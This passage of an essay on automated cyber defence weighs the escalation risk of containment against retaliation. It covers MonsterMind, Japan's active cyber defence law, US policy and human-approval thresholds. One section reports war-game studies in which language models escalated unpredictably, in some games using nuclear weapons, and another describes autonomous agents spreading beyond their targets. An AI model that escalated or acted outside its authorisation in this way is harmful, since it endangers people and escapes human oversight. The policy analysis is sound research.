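Steps 2, 3 and 4 require authority to act outside one's own network. Without it, A's software could only block the server's address, and the hospital would lose its connection to one foreign power company. In the earlier formula for chain reactions, k is close to zero when each side keeps its responses inside its own network.

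Containment also doesn't depend on knowing who the attacker is. Hugging Face shut out OpenAI's agents a week before anyone knew whose they were. Retaliation requires identifying the attacker, which is slow. Formal attribution of the attacks on Polish energy sites took more than six months, although officials may have been confident earlier. Even very accurate software would make dangerous mistakes if it retaliated often. If it retaliated against 1,000 attacks a year and identified the source correctly 99% of the time, it would strike an innocent party about ten times a year.

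### Which actions carry the risk

| Defensive action | Effect abroad | Risk of escalation | Suitable authorisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolating one's own computers | Usually none | Very low | In advance |
| Blocking foreign traffic | Some foreign users lose access | Low for one address, higher for a whole country | In advance for single addresses; a person for wider blocks |
| Deceiving the intruder | None if the decoys stay at home | Low to moderate | A person approves the decoys beforehand |
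| Disabling a foreign server | Someone else's computer stops working | High | Senior officials, case by case |
| Retaliating | Deliberate harm | Very high | Political leaders |

Deception is the hardest of these to classify. A fake payroll server only wastes an intruder's time. But fake documents about missile forces could alarm a foreign intelligence service that believed them, and a decoy file that runs code on the intruder's computer is itself an intrusion.

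The riskier actions also tend to gain less from speed. Isolating a laptop may be useless after half an hour, whereas a government loses little by waiting a day to retaliate. Disabling a foreign server can be urgent if it is directing an attack in progress, but the defender can often block its traffic in the meantime.

### MonsterMind, Japan and the United States

In 2014 Edward Snowden, a former contractor who had leaked secrets of the US National Security Agency (NSA), described an NSA program called MonsterMind. It would look for traffic that matched a foreign attack and could fire back without human approval, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *NSA planned automated cyberwarfare program*. Snowden warned that someone in China could make an attack appear to come from Russia, and "we end up shooting back at a Russian hospital". The NSA declined to comment on the specifics. Snowden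 said the program was still in development, so his account is evidence that the agency considered automatic retaliation, but not that it used it.

Japan has openly authorised action abroad but leaves the decision to people. Two laws passed in May 2025 allow the police and the armed forces to enter servers used in serious attacks and disable them. Jiji Press' *Japan to Begin Active Cyber Defense Operations in Oct* gives deleting harmful programs as an example. The powers took effect on 1 October 2026. Until November 2027, the government will not be able to collect the communications data meant to help it find such servers, according to Recorded Future's *Japan Adopts Proactive Cyber Defense Strategy* (2026).

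Japan's National Security Council expects officers to act against computers abroad, because most attacks on the country come from there. Its operating rules, *アクセス・無害化措置の運用に関する指針* (2025), provide for the council to deliberate on how to respond to an attack campaign. Security Affairs reports that an independent panel must also approve the action beforehand. But in an emergency, the law lets officers act first and notify the panel afterwards. This exception is worth watching because officials will most want to automate in emergencies.

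Japan's officers can still pick the wrong target. Recorded Future reports that 99.4% of the attack traffic Japanese agencies observed came from foreign addresses, but an address identifies only the last computer the traffic passed through, and that computer's owner may be another victim. TV Asahi's *「能動的サイバー防御」きょう開始 警察や自衛隊 攻撃サーバー侵入し無害化措置* (2026) reports that a senior government figure called the new power comparable, in cyberspace, to the ability to strike enemy bases. Foreign governments may see it the same way.

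The legal position is unsettled too. In *「能動的サイバー防御」導入と国際法上の評価*, a paper from Japan's defence research institute, Yamaguchi (2025) concludes that some states could regard such an action as a violation of their sovereignty. Japan might still be able to justify it as a countermeasure or on grounds of necessity. Yamaguchi recommends planning graded responses for different kinds of attack and testing each measure beforehand, so that it affects only its target.

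US policy encourages automation but sets few public limits on it. The national cyber strategy of March 2026 promises to adopt AI agents quickly to "securely scale network defense and disruption", according to Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations*. Disruption can mean acting on other people's computers. Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues (2026), who work at the US Army's cyber research institute, write in *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations* that recent presidential orders promoted AI without creating new policies, laws or authorities for its use in cyber operations.

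The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons requires designs that let commanders exercise appropriate judgement over the use of force, but it exempts cyber capabilities. A classified presidential memorandum from 2018 reportedly lets the defence secretary approve many offensive cyber operations without asking the president each time. Secret rules may therefore require a person's approval where public ones don't. US law generally forbids private companies to break into an attacker's computers, so a company's automatic defender can't lawfully take step 2 of the feared sequence, though it can isolate the company's own machines without anyone's approval.

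### Why the gap between machines and governments matters

*Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence* (Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani, 2026) describes a "governance latency gap", which arises when a system has to act faster than people can judge, authorise or account for the action. Its example is a power grid that must isolate a compromised substation within milliseconds, while the official procedure takes minutes or longer. As with an action envelope, people decide in advance rather than at the moment of action.

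Automated defence makes international rules harder to apply because governments ask who ordered an action and what that person intended, and no one ordered the automated action. The United Nations' rules on conduct in cyberspace apply to states, but private companies run most of the systems concerned. Yazdinejad and colleagues also point out that isolating a substation, even within the defender's own network, can disrupt a neighbouring country on the same grid. This is a good reason to warn neighbours in advance, but a weaker reason to think war might follow, because grid operators already talk to each other and know that equipment fails.

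Dotterrer and colleagues are more concerned about a cycle in which staff don't trust AI agents whose decisions they can't explain, so organisations delay using them and governments don't gain the experience they need to write good rules. Meanwhile, attackers adopt the same technology, which pushes defenders to use agents before they are ready. They mostly use "escalation", though, to mean that more people gain the ability to attack. They also cite research suggesting that AI doesn't always need a person's approval to act in the spirit of the laws of war, and that it might avoid errors people make under stress.

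A Just Security essay discusses AI agents that could run whole hacking campaigns as well as the best state hackers. Its most serious concern is nuclear weapons. An agent might spread beyond its target, or a government might wrongly think the agent was attacking the computers that control its nuclear forces. Either could cause a crisis before anyone explained the mistake. The essay is mainly about attackers, but defensive software that pursued intruders into foreign military networks would create the same danger.

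### War games with language models

In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues tested how language models behave in simulated crises. In each simulation, eight copies of the same model governed imaginary countries for 14 simulated days. Each copy chose from 27 actions, ranging from negotiation to nuclear attack, and another model described the consequences. The researchers tested five models in three scenarios, one that began peacefully, one that began with an invasion and one that began with a cyberattack. All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict. Many built up their arms, and in rare cases one used nuclear weapons. The most violent was a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training.

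Max Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with 214 national security experts in a game about a crisis between the United States and China. The models agreed with the experts on many choices but could be more aggressive. Telling a model that its simulated players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths didn't significantly change the results, which suggests that the model was a poor substitute for a group of people who disagree.

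Newer models weren't reliably calmer. In 2026 Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 nuclear crisis games against each other. At least one side used a nuclear weapon in 95% of the games, though all-out nuclear attacks were rare, and no model surrendered. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in games with no fixed end but much more aggressive when it faced a deadline. If that result holds up, giving a model less time could make it more dangerous and make it harder for people to intervene.

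These games are weak predictors of real conduct. Nobody dies in them, and a model may treat a nuclear crisis as a story that needs a dramatic ending. A list of options running from talks to nuclear war may encourage players to escalate step by step. The models also made decisions for whole governments, whereas most defensive software only decides whether to isolate a computer. The results are a good reason not to let a language model choose how to retaliate, but they provide little evidence about the danger of letting one lock an account.

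### Decades of attacks without a war

The strongest evidence against a flash war is that states have attacked each other's computers for decades without serious escalation. Lohn notes that many researchers consider the effects of cyberattacks small and reversible, and that some see them as a "pressure release valve" because they give governments an alternative to force. After Iran shot down an American drone in June 2019, for example, President Trump called off air strikes, but a US cyberattack on Iranian military computers went ahead.

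NotPetya is the closest thing there has been to a test of whether runaway software can start a wider war. Russian military hackers released the malware in 2017, and it erased data in Ukraine and then spread around the world. It did an estimated $10 billion of damage, much of it in countries that had no part in the conflict. The United States and Britain publicly blamed Russia eight months later. The United States responded with sanctions and criminal charges, and no wider war followed.

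But people decided how to respond in all these cases, and they had days or months to do so. Just Security attributes the lack of escalation partly to human operators who limited their attacks carefully and could stop them. This record is therefore good evidence that people tend to be restrained, but it doesn't show that two automatic systems with authority to retaliate would be.

Automated defences with the authority that a flash war would require appear to be rare or nonexistent. In *AI to AI Autonomous Cyber Warfare*, Wilson and Donnelly call fully autonomous cyber war between AI systems a major risk but not a current capability. Yazdinejad and colleagues describe defences that choose their own responses as largely conceptual or at an early stage. The automatic products that companies use today mostly isolate devices, lock accounts and block traffic, so they lack that authority.

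### What a few more minutes did in 1979 and 1983

Nuclear forces have faced short warning times for much longer. On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the US-Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, showed a massive Soviet launch. Data from a training exercise had entered the live system. Fighter jets and the president's airborne command post took off, though the president was not aboard. Within about six minutes, officers had checked the satellites and radars directly and found no missiles.

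Those minutes were enough because the officers had separate instruments to check. But the jets took off before the check was complete, and an opponent could have mistaken their launch for preparation to attack. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, learned of the alarm and wrote to President Carter that such errors were extremely dangerous.

Stanislav Petrov also looked for separate evidence when Soviet satellites reported five missiles in 1983. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that Petrov called the early-warning radar operators, who saw nothing. Petrov also knew that the satellite system was new and might not work, but he later put the chance that the attack was real at about 50%.

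Scharre doubts that an automatic system would have questioned its own sensors. His interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, objected that a modern language model could understand what was at stake and judge whether an attack with five missiles made sense. She may be right about some models, but their behaviour varied widely in the war games. A model would also have to wait for the radars, because they can't detect a missile until it rises above the horizon.

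Suppose a missile takes 30 minutes to arrive. Satellites need 2 minutes to detect it, officers need 5 to assess the warning and reach the president, and crews need 8 to launch their own missiles before the incoming ones land. The president then has 15 minutes to decide. If the missile comes from a nearby submarine and takes only 15 minutes, the same steps leave no time to decide. Scharre sees a legitimate use for AI in analysing the warning, because faster and more reliable analysis would give the president more time.

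Taking missiles off high alert would remove the deadline instead. In 1997 Bruce Blair, Harold Feiveson and Frank von Hippel proposed measures such as storing warheads apart from their missiles, so that a launch would take hours or days. There was a partial precedent in 1991, when President George H. W. Bush took the US bomber force and 450 missiles off alert and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, responded with similar steps. A country whose submarines can survive a first strike doesn't need to launch on a warning, because it can retaliate afterwards.

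Critics reply that the danger could return in a crisis. If one country started putting its warheads back, the other might fear an attack and rush to do the same, or strike first. Each side would also need a way to verify that the other's missiles were off alert. These objections carry less weight for cyber defence, where a country can give up automatic retaliation and keep automatic containment. It still needs backups and a separate way to communicate, so that an attack can't destroy its ability to respond later.

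### Thresholds, records and hotlines

Yazdinejad and colleagues propose a rule for when a machine must hand a decision to a person:

t > T, or confidence < τC, or risk > τR, or externality > τX

The machine must stop or restrict its actions and call a person if any of these conditions is true. Here t is presumably how long the machine has been acting alone, and T is the time limit. Confidence is the machine's estimate of how likely the attack is to be real, risk is the harm its response might do, and externality is the effect on other organisations. The operator and regulators set the limits T, τC, τR and τX.

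Suppose a bank's software estimates a 97% chance that the bank is under attack, and its planned response is to block 300 addresses at a foreign cloud company. The estimate is above the 95% minimum for blocking them automatically, but the block would affect an estimated 40,000 outside customers, and the limit is 1,000. The software therefore alerts a person and meanwhile blocks only the three addresses that are sending malicious traffic.

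This rule's weakness is that software often can't determine who depends on a foreign computer, so its estimate of externality may be badly wrong. A flat ban on changing anything outside the defender's own network is cruder but much easier to check. The proposal is also unclear about deception, which it lists both as an action a machine may take alone and as one that requires a person.

Yazdinejad and colleagues would also require a tamper-resistant record of what the software detected, how it assessed the evidence and what it did. A government could use the record to show another government that a faulty rule caused an incident and that no one had ordered an attack. But the record might reveal how the government detects intruders, and a hostile government might assume it was forged. If the two governments had agreed before the incident on an outside body they both trust, that body could examine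 the record.

Hotlines give leaders a way to explain an incident while it is still going on. The United States and Russia agreed in 2013 to set up a direct line for cyber incidents, and in 2024 the United Nations opened a directory of officials whom other governments can contact in an emergency. But if each side's software retaliates every few seconds, the situation will have changed before an official answers the phone. A hotline is therefore useful only if the software has to pause long enough for officials to talk.

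An essay in Just Security argues that a complete ban on autonomous cyber agents is unlikely to succeed because states have too much to gain from them. It recommends instead that states promise not to use these agents against nuclear command systems, and that the US require executive-level approval and a written risk assessment for high-risk operations that use them. Other governments would find the promise hard to verify. The approval rule is easier to adopt because a government can impose it on its own forces without other states' agreement.
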